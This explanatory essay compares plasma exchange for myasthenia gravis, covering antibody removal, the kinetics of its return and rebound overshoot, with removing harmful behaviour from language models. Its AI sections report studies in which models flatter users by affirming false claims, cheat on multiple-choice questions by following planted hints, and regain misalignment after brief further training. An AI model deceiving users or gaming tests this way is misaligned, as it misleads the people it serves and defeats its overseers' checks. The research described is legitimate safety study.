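# Plasma exchange as a model for removing harmful learned behaviour from AI systems: why removal without suppressing regrowth fails

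## Antibodies, plasma exchange and learned behaviour in AI models

Plasma exchange is a medical procedure that separates a patient's plasma, the liquid part of blood, from the blood cells, discards it and replaces it with albumin solution or donor plasma. Doctors use it mostly to treat diseases in which the immune system makes autoantibodies, antibodies that bind the body's own tissue and can damage it. Symptoms often improve quickly, but the cells that made the autoantibodies stay in the body, and the level in the blood rises again unless they stop making them. Developers of AI language models face a similar problem. They can train a harmful behaviour out of a model until tests no longer find it, and then see it return after a little more training.

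In myasthenia gravis, autoantibodies disrupt the junction between nerve and muscle, most often by binding the acetylcholine receptor, the protein through which a muscle receives the nerve's signal. This weakens the muscles, and when the weakness reaches the breathing muscles, it is called a myasthenic crisis. *Suitable indications of eculizumab for patients with refractory generalized myasthenia gravis* describes a 21-year-old woman who came to hospital with a weak neck, weak limbs and shortness of breath. She soon went into crisis, and her doctors treated her with plasma exchange. One class of immunosuppressive drug had damaged her liver and infusions of donor antibody had lowered her white cell count, so only the steroid prednisolone and further exchanges were left as treatments. She then had two exchange sessions every three weeks to prevent another crisis.

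Her schedule fits how long the benefit usually lasts. According to *Therapeutic Plasma Exchange (TPE)*, a patient guide from the Myasthenia Gravis Foundation of America, people tend to notice more strength after the first few sessions, which are one to three days apart. Most who have five exchanges over one to two weeks stay stronger for one to two months. Weakness can then recur as the antibody returns to its old level.

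In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) asked QwQ-32B, a language model anyone can download, factual questions, mostly under an instruction to please a user who had stated a wrong answer. On 71.1% of the test questions, the model affirmed the false claim in at least one of three attempts, although it had answered correctly when the prompt applied no pressure. Tang and Khanna then trained it to answer under pressure as it did without pressure, and the figure fell to 1.1%. Ten further training steps on deceptive examples raised it to 65.2%. A hundred steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions instead left it at 2.2%, so the deception returned because of the content of the later training, not because of further training in itself.

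### How the immune system learns to make an antibody

The body holds an enormous number of B cells, white blood cells that each carry receptors of a single shape. Each B cell assembles its receptor genes from segments joined largely at random, so the population as a whole can bind almost any molecule. An antigen is a molecule that some of these receptors fit. The few existing B cells that fit an antigen begin to divide when they bind it and receive a second signal from helper T cells that recognise fragments of the same antigen.

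In lymph nodes and the spleen, the dividing B cells then mutate their receptor genes at a high rate. Most mutations weaken binding or have no effect. Cells whose receptors bind more tightly capture more antigen, receive more help from T cells and leave more descendants, while many of the others die. After some weeks, the typical antibody binds far more strongly than the first ones did.

Two kinds of cell outlast an immune response. Plasma cells secrete antibody, and the long-lived ones, mostly in the bone marrow, can do so for years without meeting the antigen again. Memory B cells secrete no antibody while they rest, but quickly produce new antibody-secreting cells if the antigen reappears. Vaccines depend on these cells. In an autoimmune disease they harm the patient, because the antigen is part of the body and never goes away.

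### A plasma exchange session

A nurse usually puts a needle into a vein in each arm, one to draw blood and one to return it. If the arm veins are unsuitable, a doctor places a two-channel catheter in a large vein of the neck or shoulder. According to Oliver and Patriquin's *Therapeutic apheresis*, a chapter of the Canadian Blood Services guide to transfusion, a flow of 60 to 120 millilitres a minute is needed to finish in reasonable time, ideally under three hours. The machine adds citrate, which prevents clotting by binding calcium, and staff infuse calcium to compensate. Low blood calcium causes tingling around the mouth and in the fingers, and in severe cases seizures or a disturbed heartbeat.

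Most machines separate the blood in a centrifuge. The heavier cells move outwards, and the machine draws off nearly 80% of the plasma that passes through. Other machines use a membrane whose pores let plasma through and hold the cells back. This extracts only about 30% of the plasma, so the session takes longer, and it needs a faster blood flow and therefore a central catheter. Both methods discard the plasma and return the blood cells to the patient with a replacement fluid.

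That fluid is usually a 5% solution of albumin, the main protein that holds water in the blood vessels. Doctors use donor plasma instead when the patient also lacks something that healthy plasma contains. In thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a clotting disease, patients lack working ADAMTS13, an enzyme that donor plasma supplies. *Research priorities for therapeutic plasma exchange in critically ill patients* (David, Russell and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes plasma exchange as two procedures in one, removal and replacement.

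A session typically exchanges 1.0 to 1.5 times the patient's plasma volume and removes about 65 to 80% of the substances dissolved in the bloodstream. One session is rarely enough for IgG, the most common class of antibody, because much of it sits in the tissues and moves back into the blood afterwards. Doctors therefore prescribe a series, and for myasthenia five sessions is a reasonable estimate. The review *Myasthenia gravis* gives five to six exchanges of two to three litres each, on alternate days, while David and colleagues report that most intensive care centres use three to five sessions.

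Whether it uses a centrifuge or a filter, plasma exchange removes autoantibodies along with the rest of the plasma. When albumin replaces the plasma, the patient loses clotting factors, but these recover within one to three days and the loss seldom causes serious bleeding. The exchange also removes antibodies against infections. *Effect of therapeutic plasma exchange on immunoglobulins in myasthenia gravis* (2016) followed ten patients and found that these protective antibodies fell in much the same way as other IgG but stayed at levels associated with protection. The exchange can also remove medicines, including the antibody drugs that doctors use to treat the disease, so Oliver and Patriquin advise giving those drugs after the course has ended.

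David and colleagues point out that a raised level of a seemingly harmful molecule may be part of how the body compensates for an illness, in which case removing it could do harm. Some columns bind only chosen molecules and return the rest of the plasma, but they are not widely available in Canadian hospitals, partly because of their price.

### Weights, activations and training

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that don't change in ordinary use. QwQ-32B has about 32 billion of them. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes anew for each input, layer by layer.

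Researchers can change a model's activations without changing its weights. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) ran the same prompts through the original version of a model and a version that had come to misbehave. It copied selected activations from the original into the misbehaving version, left all of that version's weights as they were, and so traced where in the network the bad behaviour arose.

At a given layer, the activations for one token form a list of several thousand numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space. Researchers call such a direction a representation of the property. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the property's direction, with length one, the dot product *h · v* measures how strongly the property is present. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work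 in which a single direction governed whether a model refused a request.

Training changes the weights in small steps. Write θ for all the weights together, *x* for a prompt and *y* for the text that the trainer wants after it. The loss is

L(θ) = −log p(*y* | *x*; θ),

which is small when the model gives *y* a high probability. The gradient *g* of L is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, so a training step moves the other way:

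θ → θ − η*g*,

where η, the learning rate, is a small number. Practical methods rescale *g* before they use it, but the idea is the same. A developer first trains a model on a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The repair of QwQ-32B was fine-tuning of 500 steps, applied to a small set of add-on weights. The ten steps that undid most of it used the same learning rate and, like the repair, one example at a time.

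Reinforcement learning needs no model answer to copy. The model writes several answers of its own, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, used it on models that they had first trained to cheat at multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option. In their standard version the model wrote four answers to each question. The true option earned a reward *r* of +1 and the planted option −1, and the weight that each answer carried in training was

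A = (*r* − μ) / σ,

with μ the average reward of the four and σ their spread. If all four answers earn the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Reinforcement learning of this type can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, much as an antigen can only enlarge a population of B cells that already bind it.

### Product, source and driver

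In both fields, it helps to distinguish between the harmful thing, its source, and whatever sustains or adds to that source.

| | Patient | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Autoantibody | Harmful output |
| Source | Plasma cells and memory B cells | Weights |
| Driver | Antigen and helper T cells | Training signal: the examples and rewards used in further training |

Plasma exchange removes the antibodies that immune cells produce. There is good evidence that these antibodies matter in myasthenia. *Function of circulating antibody to acetylcholine receptor in myasthenia gravis* (1978) reports that patients' strength rose at least two days after their receptor antibody fell, and that strength followed the level of this antibody more closely than that of total IgG. Dau, Denys and colleagues (1977) combined exchange with two immunosuppressive drugs in five patients and found that relapses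 coincided with a rebound of the antibody.

The source of an antibody can shrink long before the antibody level falls. In *Normalized circulating Tfh and Th17 associates with improvement in myasthenia gravis*, a drug that destroys B cells had cut their number in the blood by 98.7% after four weeks, but receptor antibody was not clearly lower until week twelve. Plasma cells probably explain the delay, since they lack the surface protein that the drug binds. Yet the patients had already improved markedly at four weeks, so the antibody level in the blood does not fully explain the disease. Comparisons between patients also support this. *No correlation between acetylcholine receptor antibody concentration and individual clinical symptoms* includes a man who lost all his symptoms while his blood still held 8.6 nanomoles of antibody per litre, more than another patient in the series had when ill,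 before treatment.

A filter that blocks a model's bad answers acts on the output and leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting a direction from the activations acts a step earlier. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but perhaps not the ones that matter most. After QwQ-32B was repaired, Tang and Khanna found that the pressure in the prompt was still detectable in its activations. The repair appeared as an opposing shift in the late layers, which they suggest a few gradient steps can cancel. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that safety training sharply lowered the probability a model gave to a harmful text, and that fine-tuning on insecure code then brought that probability back close to its level before any safety training. In that case, safety training seems to have masked a harmful tendency that the model already had.

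The results of He and colleagues show how new examples of a harmful behaviour drive its return after correction. Corrective fine-tuning reduced the cheating of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 70.3% to 5.9%. Training on 2,000 new examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%, whereas 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning raised it only to 11.1%. Even the smaller rise needs careful interpretation, because part of what looks like relapse may be an ordinary effect of more training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made repaired models follow misleading cues more often, but it had the same effect on the original, unrepaired model.

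Clinicians and developers must decide when it is enough to remove the product, or part of the source, and when they must also stop production. Clinicians stop production with immunosuppression, and developers stop it with training-time suppression, which is any measure that keeps a behaviour from forming while training continues.

Medicine has decades of experience with antibodies that return after plasma exchange, but whether its lessons apply to AI models is an open question. No established theory connects the two fields, so each part of the analogy has to be tested separately. One clear difference is that plasma cells secrete antibody continuously, while a model's weights stay the same until somebody trains it again. If a harmful behaviour reappears in a model that nobody has retrained, it was there all along, and the tests did not use prompts that trigger it.

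## How much antibody an exchange removes, and how fast it returns

Plasma cells keep secreting antibody during and after a course of plasma exchange. *Kinetics modeling of plasma exchange* (1988) lists a few measurements that are enough to estimate how far the antibody level falls and how soon it recovers: the volume exchanged relative to the patient's plasma volume, the amount of antibody inside and outside the blood vessels, how easily it moves between the two, and how fast the body makes it and breaks it down.

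### Within one session

The machine returns replacement fluid to the patient while it is still drawing plasma, so the plasma it draws becomes steadily more dilute. Suppose that the fluid mixes with the patient's plasma at once, and that no antibody enters the blood from the tissues during the session. Let *V* be the patient's plasma volume, *E* the volume exchanged so far and *C* the concentration of antibody. Exchanging a small extra volume d*E* takes out an amount *C* d*E*, which lowers the concentration by *C* d*E* / *V*. Hence

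d*C*/d*E* = −*C*/*V*,

and the solution is

*C* = *C*₀ exp(−*E*/*V*),

where *C*₀ is the concentration at the start. After an exchange of one plasma volume, exp(−1) or 37% of the antibody remains in the blood. After 1.4 plasma volumes, about 25% remains. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Application of Plasma Exchange in Steroid-Responsive Encephalopathy*, give the matching figures for removal, 63% and 75%.

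Each further litre exchanged removes less antibody than the one before. Exchanging the first half of a plasma volume removes 39% of the antibody initially in the blood, the next half-volume 24%, the next 14% and the next 9%, though each takes the same time and the same amount of albumin. This is why doctors prescribe several moderate sessions rather than one very long one.

To plan a session, clinicians estimate the patient's plasma volume from weight and haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Jiang and colleagues multiply the weight in kilograms by 0.065 to get litres of blood, then multiply by one minus the haematocrit. A 70 kg person with a haematocrit of 45% therefore has about 2.5 litres of plasma. An exchange of three litres is then 1.2 plasma volumes and should leave 30% of the antibody in the blood.

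Measured removal is often close to what the formula predicts. David and colleagues put the fall in IgG at 65–70% in the first session. Autoantibodies fell less in a French study of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels (Sallee, Resseguier and colleagues, 2024, *Immunoadsorption and Plasma Exchange are Comparable*). A typical session exchanged 53 millilitres per kilogram, which is roughly 1.2 to 1.4 plasma volumes at a haematocrit between 30 and 40%. The formula predicts a fall of about 70% for that volume, but the median fall in the first session was 53%. Antibody seeping back from the tissues during a session of under two hours can explain only one or two percentage points of the difference, and the cause of the rest is unclear.

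### Antibody outside the blood

IgG moves slowly between the blood and the tissues. *Parameter Identification for a Model of Neonatal Fc Receptor-Mediated Recycling* (Kendrick, Evans and colleagues, 2019) gives a rate of 0.51 per day for flow out of the plasma and 0.41 per day for return. The two flows balance when the tissues hold 1.24 grams of IgG for every gram in the plasma (0.51/0.41), so the plasma then holds about 45% of the total.

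With 45% of the body's IgG in the blood, a session that removes 63% of the IgG there removes about 28% of the body's total (0.63 × 0.45). If blood and tissues then mix fully, both settle at 72% of their original level. If they mix fully before each session, each later session removes 28% of what is left, and about 19% (0.72⁵) remains after five sessions.

| Session of one plasma volume | Level in blood immediately afterwards | Level after blood and tissues have mixed |
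|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 72% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% |
| 3 | 19% | 37% |
| 4 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 10% | 19% |

After the fifth session, the antibody level in the blood nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%, even though the calculation includes no new production. The rise comes from redistribution, as antibody moves from the tissues back into the blood. A doctor who tests the blood straight after the last session and again a few days later could mistake this for regrowth. A sample taken straight after a session also overstates how much antibody the treatment has removed from the body.

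Full mixing between sessions is an approximation. With the rates above, the imbalance between blood and tissues halves about every 18 hours. *The Production Processes and Biological Effects of Intravenous Immunoglobulin* reports a similar pace for infused donor antibody, which reaches balance with the tissues in three to five days. Jiang and colleagues recommend 24 to 48 hours between sessions, enough time for the imbalance to shrink by 60% to 84%. When the calculation includes this incomplete mixing, five sessions on alternate days leave about 22% of the body's IgG, and five daily sessions leave about 27%. Daily treatment lowers the blood level sooner but removes less in total, because the tissues have less time to refill the blood between sessions.

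The share of IgG in the blood is also uncertain. Gable and Guptill (2020), in *Antagonism of the Neonatal Fc Receptor as an Emerging Treatment*, state that an exchange of one plasma volume lowers the blood level by 60% and the body's stores by 20%. Those figures imply that only a third of the IgG is in the blood, so five sessions would leave 33% of the body's stores. Plasma donation provides another check. According to *Potential Health Consequences of Regular Blood Donation*, a donation of 750 millilitres takes 5–10% of the donor's IgG. The calculation that assumes 45% is in the blood gives about 10%, at the top of that range, so it may slightly overestimate how much an exchange removes.

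Jiang and colleagues are more optimistic still, saying that five sessions within seven to ten days can remove 90% of the body's antibody load when production is moderate. With full mixing and no production, five sessions of 1.5 plasma volumes would remove 88%, and five of one plasma volume would remove 81%. In the patients Sallee and colleagues followed, autoantibody in the blood had fallen by a median of 96% at the end of the seventh session, which agrees well with the 96–98% calculated for sessions of that size. However, this was measured at the end of a session, and the patients were also taking drugs that suppress antibody production.

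IgM, the class of antibody that the body makes first in a new infection, behaves differently. Each molecule consists of five antibody units joined in a ring. Because IgM is so large, most of it stays in the blood, where the machine can reach it, and little flows back from the tissues afterwards. David and colleagues report that one session with a high exchange volume can remove 86–92% of a substance like this. By the exponential formula, that would require exchanging 2.0 to 2.5 plasma volumes. *Lessons learned from immunoadsorption for hyperviscosity in IgM multiple myeloma* describes a patient with an IgM-producing tumour whose IgM level fell by 78% after two exchanges.

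### Production and loss

Between sessions and after the last one, the body makes new antibody and breaks down old antibody. Let *B* be the total amount of an antibody in the body, *P* the amount that plasma cells produce per day, and *k* the fraction that the body breaks down per day. Then

d*B*/d*t* = *P* − *kB*.

The level is steady when production equals loss, which happens at *B* = *P*/*k*. If *B* is below that value, production exceeds loss and the level rises. The gap between *B* and *P*/*k* shrinks by the same fraction each day, so that

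*B*(*t*) = *P*/*k* + (*B*₀ − *P*/*k*) exp(−*kt*),

where *B*₀ is the amount left at the end of the exchange course.

Gable and Guptill give IgG a half-life of 21 days, so *k* = ln 2/21, or 0.033 per day. If the patient's level was steady before treatment, production must have matched this loss, with the body replacing about 3.3% of its IgG every day. Five sessions leave 19% of the original level, so the fraction present on day *t* is 1 − 0.81 × exp(−*kt*). This gives about 76% on day 37 and about 99% on day 130.

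Suppose a drug cuts production by 90% from the day the exchanges end and leaves *k* unchanged, so the steady level falls to 10%. On day 37 the patient's level is 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.295, or about 13%. A patient who takes the same drug without any exchange starts at 100% and is at 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.295, or about 37%, on day 37.

| | Day 0 | Day 37 | Day 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange only | 19% | 76% | 99% |
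| Exchange, and production cut by 90% | 19% | 13% | 10% |
| Production cut by 90%, no exchange | 100% | 37% | 11% |

The starting amount *B*₀ does not affect the level the antibody finally reaches, and only slightly affects how quickly it gets there. In this example, the antibody returns to 70% of its original level after 30 days. If further sessions had removed the remaining 19% from the body, this return would have taken 36 days, a delay of less than a week.

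Cutting production lowers the final antibody level, but slowly, because the antibody already in the body has to decay. The drug alone takes 70 days to bring the level down to 19%, which the exchanges reach in about ten days. By day 130, patients who had the drug have almost the same level whether or not they also had exchanges. The exchange is therefore most useful in the first weeks, when a patient with failing breathing muscles cannot wait for the drug to work. Real drugs also take time to reduce production, so without an exchange the level would stay high for longer than the table shows.

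The same equation explains why substances return at different speeds. *Partial plasma exchange using albumin replacement* found that most plasma constituents were back near their earlier levels within 48 to 72 hours. IgG, IgM, cholesterol and some clotting and immune proteins took longer. IgM has a half-life of only about five days, so after any fall it should regain half of what was lost in five days and nearly all of it within a month. An exchange removes a larger share of IgM than of IgG, but IgM returns sooner.

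### Why the half-life of IgG changes

The example treats *k* as a constant, but for IgG it depends on the level. The cells that line the blood vessels constantly take in small amounts of plasma and break down the proteins in it. Some IgG escapes because a receptor called FcRn binds it in acidic compartments inside the cell and returns it to the blood. The cell destroys the IgG when no receptor is free to bind it. IgM does not bind FcRn, which helps to explain its short half-life. *Polyclonal IgG therapy in neurologic and neuromuscular disease* reports that IgG also has a very short half-life and a low level in the rare people with FcRn mutations.

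A cell has a limited number of these receptors. When IgG is plentiful they fill up, and a larger share of the IgG goes to destruction. When IgG is scarce, most of it finds a receptor. Kendrick, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of a Compartmental Model of Endogenous Immunoglobulin G Metabolism*, write the fraction of plasma IgG lost per day as

*u* − *R*/(*K* + *x*),

where *x* is the amount of IgG in the plasma, *u* is the rate at which cells take it in, *R* is the most that the receptors can recycle in a day, and *K* is the amount of IgG at which they work at half that maximum. As *x* falls, the recycling term grows and the loss shrinks.

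Kendrick and colleagues (2019) fitted a more detailed version of the model to data from 41 people with widely different IgG levels. Their fitted constants give a half-life of about 20 days at a normal IgG level and about 38 days at 19% of normal. This is plausible, since immunodeficient patients, who make little IgG of their own, clear infused IgG with a half-life of 33 to 36 days. The rest of the model is less certain, because when they fitted it to measurements from single individuals over time, very different sets of constants often matched the data almost equally well.

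If the half-life varies in this way, antibody returns somewhat faster after an exchange, reaching about 85% on day 37 instead of 76%, because the body destroys less of what it has. Recycling also weakens the effect of a drug that suppresses production. A 90% cut in all IgG production would bring the steady level down to about 19%, not the 10% that the simple equation predicts. Combining the two treatments would still lower antibody faster than the drug alone. With the drug, the level would stay near 19% after five exchanges, while a patient who took only the drug would have about 45% left on day 37.

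FcRn doesn't distinguish autoantibodies from useful IgG, so an autoantibody's half-life depends on the total level of IgG. If a drug stopped production of only the autoantibody, total IgG would still recover, and the autoantibody's half-life would soon return to normal. Gable and Guptill cite an estimate that FcRn returns 42% more IgG to the blood than the body produces. Drugs that block the receptor raise *k*, which lowers IgG without reducing its production. Repeated doses of one such drug, efgartigimod, lowered total IgG by about 75% in healthy volunteers.

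### Measurements in patients

*Immunomodulatory Aspects of Therapeutic Plasma Exchange in Neurological Disorders* (Foettinger, Pilz and colleagues, 2023) followed ten patients at a hospital in Salzburg. Eight had five sessions, one had four and one had three. Each session exchanged three litres of plasma for albumin solution, with one to three days between sessions. The researchers measured antibodies against measles, tetanus, hepatitis B and several other infections before the first session, straight after the last one, and at two later visits.

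Straight after the last session, these antibodies had fallen by 86% on average, slightly less than the roughly 90% calculated for five sessions of one plasma volume. They were back to 55% of their original level at a median of 37 days, and to 101% at about 130 days. Total IgM and IgA (another class that FcRn does not recycle) had almost completely recovered by the first of these visits, as their short half-lives would suggest.

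The return to the original level by 130 days fits the production-and-loss equation well, but the 55% on day 37 is much lower than the predicted 76%. Greater removal cannot explain the difference, because even if the exchanges had removed all the antibody, the equation with a 21-day half-life and unchanged production would give 71% by then. FcRn recycling raises the prediction, which widens the gap. Production may have fallen in the weeks after treatment, or the patients may have been unusual. Gable and Guptill describe a faster recovery in myasthenia gravis, with IgG close to its original level about six weeks after a course, which is nearer to the prediction.

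The Salzburg study has too little data to settle the question. Most of the patients later received infusions of donor antibody or immunosuppression, and Foettinger and colleagues excluded all measurements taken after those treatments because they would have been affected. The data include antibody levels from six patients at the first follow-up and only two at the second. The average also hides large differences between antibodies. At the first follow-up, antibody against hepatitis B had reached only 27% of its earlier level, while IgM against tick-borne encephalitis had reached 81%.

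All of these were protective antibodies, left by vaccination or past infection, so the study did not measure how quickly autoantibodies return. The cells that make an autoantibody may be more active, because their antigen is always present. However, Foettinger and colleagues cite earlier work on myasthenia in which autoantibodies recovered similarly. In their own study they saw no overshoot (a rebound past the original level), though with so few blood samples they could have missed a brief one.

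The numbers of B cells and T cells in the blood did not change significantly, as expected of a procedure that returns the blood cells to the patient. This is weak evidence about the source of the antibody, because follow-up counts were available for only four patients and then two, and a blood count does not include the plasma cells in the bone marrow. The recovery of the antibodies is better evidence that these plasma cells survived the treatment and kept producing antibody.

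## Whether removing antibody provokes the body to make more

Antibody levels can rise after plasma exchange because some antibody flows back into the blood from the tissues and plasma cells keep making more at their usual rate. Removing antibody might also lead the body to make it faster. If so, an exchange without immunosuppression could leave a patient with more autoantibody than before.

If the antibody level was steady before treatment, redistribution and ordinary production can bring it back to its starting point but not past it. IgG breaks down more slowly after an exchange, but this only speeds up the return, because breakdown goes back to its usual rate as total IgG recovers. A rise past the starting point suggests that production has increased, though the cause may be a disease flare or a lower dose of an immunosuppressive drug rather than the exchange. If the antibody level was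 already rising before the exchange, it may pass its old level without any change in production.

### Removing one antibody from rabbits

In *Regulation of Antibody Formation by Serum Antibody*, Graf and Uhr (1969) injected rabbits with cow albumin and with T2, a virus that infects bacteria. Two to three weeks later they drew plasma from the rabbits, exposed it to cellulose coated with cow albumin, and returned it. The cellulose removed most of the antibody against albumin and none of the antibody against T2. The level of albumin antibody began to rise after a day or two and usually peaked five days after the removal, while the level of T2 antibody did not change.

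Cow albumin leaking from the cellulose could have caused the rise by acting as a booster vaccination. To check this, Graf and Uhr had labelled the albumin with radioactive iodine. Only traces of radioactivity reached the plasma, and the radioactive material did not behave like albumin when separated by size. They also could not show that it provoked a response in rabbits already exposed to the antigen. As well as testing for feedback, Graf and Uhr suggest in *A Method of Removal of Specific Antibody from Immunized Rabbits* that removing an antibody might help to treat some human diseases.

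A year later, Bystryn, Graf and Uhr (1970), in the second part of *Regulation of Antibody Formation by Serum Antibody*, measured a clear overshoot. They immunised rabbits against two antigens and, 18 to 55 days later, exchanged their blood for blood from rabbits immunised against only one of the two. The level of antibody to that antigen stayed steady, while the level of the other antibody fell by 50–84%. The depleted antibody then rose quickly for one or two days and more slowly after that. It peaked after eight days on average, at 48–222% above its level before the exchange.

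The antibody that stayed steady serves as a control, because both antibodies were in the same animal and were exposed to the same transfusion, the same stress and the same change in total antibody. If the procedure had made the rabbits produce more antibody of every kind, or break all of it down more slowly, both levels would have risen. Only the level of the depleted antibody rose, so the cause had to be something specific to that antibody, and the obvious candidate is its loss from the blood.

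Bystryn and colleagues tested for redistribution by injecting a third antibody four to seven days before the exchange. The rabbits did not make this antibody, so its level could rise afterwards only if it flowed back from the tissues. They found that redistribution was not a major factor in the overshoot. Their measurements leave more doubt, because they tested how well the serum neutralised its target, which depends on the antibody's quality as well as its amount. They ruled out a shift between IgM and IgG but not other changes in quality. Antibodies tend to bind more tightly in the weeks after an immunisation, which could explain part of the increase.

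Euler, Krey and colleagues (1985), in *Membrane plasmapheresis technique in rats*, reported the same rebound in a second species. But Junghans (1997), in *IgG biosynthesis*, rejected such feedback for IgG, and Goldammer, Derfler and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of plasma immunoglobulin level on antibody synthesis*, cited animal studies in which production did not increase after antibody removal. Both sides could be right if they are measuring different things, because IgG is a mixture of a vast number of antibodies, and production of one could triple with hardly any effect on the total.

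### How an antibody could limit its own production

Graf and Uhr took their results as evidence that antibody in the blood regulates the production of more. It could do so in at least two ways. Antibody can cover an antigen or help clear it, so that fewer B cells bind it. B cells also carry an inhibitory receptor for IgG. When a B cell binds an antigen that already has IgG attached, this receptor weakens the signal to divide. Removing the antibody would expose the antigen and lift the inhibition, so memory B cells could multiply and produce new antibody-secreting cells.

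Doctors use antibody to prevent an immune response. A pregnant woman whose red cells lack the Rh factor may make antibodies against the factor if her fetus's cells carry it, and an injection of ready-made antibody against it usually prevents this. But when researchers inject antibody together with its antigen, IgM strengthens the response to large antigens such as red cells, and IgG can strengthen the response to soluble proteins. The effect of removing an antibody may therefore differ from one antigen to another.

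The proposed mechanism also requires antigen and B cells that respond to it. Long-lived plasma cells secrete antibody without contact with their antigen, so lifting the inhibition should not affect them. Antibody from a childhood vaccination would then be unlikely to overshoot its level before removal, but an autoantibody might, because its antigen persists.

### Looking for overshoot in patients

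By the early 1980s, some doctors recommended adding cytotoxic drugs, which kill dividing cells, to every course of plasma exchange for an immune disease. Animal experiments had led them to expect an antibody overshoot. Derksen, Schuurman and colleagues (1984) looked for an overshoot in seven patients with immune diseases, seven with other diseases and one healthy volunteer. They measured total immunoglobulins, autoantibodies, natural antibodies against other blood groups, and antibodies after a booster vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and polio. The vaccine antibodies are the most similar to those in the rabbit experiments, because the rabbits had also been exposed to their antigens recently.

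Derksen and colleagues concluded that overshoot does not generally occur in humans, and saw no reason to add cytotoxic drugs to prevent it. They also confirmed that corticosteroids given straight after a course of exchange can lower autoantibody levels, so a drug can be useful at that point even if the exchange has not stimulated antibody production.

*Effect of therapeutic plasma exchange on immunoglobulins in myasthenia gravis* measured receptor antibody, the autoantibody that matters most in that disease. The ten patients had a median of six exchanges in their first course, and by the last day their receptor antibody had fallen by about 60–70%. Three weeks later, average receptor antibody and total IgG were both still more than 20% below their starting levels. The researchers generally saw no overshoot, and the receptor antibody did not recover unusually fast. Total IgG is a useful comparison,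 much like the steady antibody in the rabbits, because feedback on the autoantibody alone should have made the autoantibody recover faster than total IgG. Other medicines could have slowed the recovery, but they had no obvious effect on it.

Goldammer and colleagues measured production more directly, in eight patients who had immunoadsorption, a treatment that binds antibodies to a column and returns the rest of the plasma. Every antibody contains smaller protein parts called light chains. Antibody-secreting cells make more light chains than they need and release the surplus as free light chains. The kidneys clear these within hours, so their level in the blood tracks current production. After treatment, free light chains returned to their earlier level within a day and stayed there. Total IgG returned to its earlier level in 88% of patients and stayed lower in the rest, while specific antibodies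 returned to theirs in 43% and stayed lower in the rest.

Goldammer and colleagues conclude that no feedback mechanism regulates antibody production. That is too strong, because free light chains come from all antibody-secreting cells, and a large increase in the few that make one autoantibody would barely change the total. Their measurements of specific antibodies, which are more relevant to the rabbit experiments, also showed no sign of overshoot.

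Evidence that antibodies return to their old level, by contrast, is easy to find. In *Impact of immunoadsorption on autoantibodies and physical performance in post-COVID patients*, 18 people had five days of immunoadsorption. Their autoantibodies against receptors for adrenaline and acetylcholine fell sharply, but were back at their starting levels 12 and 24 weeks later. *Clinical features, pathogenesis, and treatment of myasthenia gravis*, a supplement to the German guidelines, likewise reports that the benefit of plasma exchange without immunosuppression lasts only several weeks.

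These studies are too small to rule out an occasional overshoot. If it happened to one patient in twenty, a study of ten patients would include no cases about 60% of the time.

### Patients whose antibody did overshoot

*Myasthenia gravis exacerbation in association with antibody overshoot following plasmapheresis* (Ching, Richards and colleagues, 2021) describes five people whose receptor antibody rose above its original level after 3 to 12 exchanges. The highest measurement was a median of 1,292% of the starting level and came a median of six weeks after the last exchange. Four of the five people got worse as the antibody overshot.

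Only a large increase in production could cause a rise of that size. If a patient with those median values had a steady antibody level before treatment and 19% of that level after the last exchange, production would have had to run at about 17 times its old rate for the whole six weeks. This assumes a half-life of 21 days. Even if the body had stopped breaking the antibody down, production at the old rate would have brought it to only about 160% of its original level.

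It is harder to say whether the exchanges caused the increase. Doctors often use plasma exchange when myasthenia is getting worse, and worsening disease could raise antibody levels and aggravate symptoms without any feedback. The series had no comparison group of similar patients who did not have exchanges. All five patients overshot, presumably because Ching and colleagues chose them for that reason, so the series cannot show how common overshoot is.

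The review *Myasthenia gravis* notes that efgartigimod, the FcRn blocker, also lowers IgG without directly depleting B cells or plasma cells. The drug therefore offers another way to look for feedback. Kawama, Warabi and colleagues (2023), in *Exacerbation of Thymoma-Associated Myasthenia Gravis Following Efgartigimod Treatment*, report two patients whose receptor antibody overshot on the drug. Both had had surgery for a thymoma, a tumour of the thymus, where T cells mature.

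One patient, a 52-year-old man, had an antibody level that varied between 50 and 100 nanomoles per litre over the previous two years. He had a myasthenic crisis, was treated with four plasma exchanges and other treatments, then began efgartigimod and improved. Two weeks into the second cycle, his neck became too weak to hold up his head, and he later needed a ventilator again. His antibody level reached 346.2 nanomoles per litre while his total IgG was low. The other patient, a 53-year-old woman, had kept a level of 2 to 3 nanomoles per litre for two years. After her third cycle of efgartigimod, it rose to 69.5. A year after her earlier measurements, it was still higher than before, although she had stopped the drug.

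Efgartigimod speeds up the breakdown of all IgG, so production of the receptor antibody must have risen enough to outweigh that. Feedback could explain why this antibody rose while total IgG stayed low, but so could the tumours. The truck driver's thymoma had spread, and Kawama and colleagues suggest that the remaining tumour may have driven the excess antibody, although a scan showed it had shrunk slightly. The woman's case surprised them more, because surgeons had removed her thymoma eight years earlier and her antibody had been stable.

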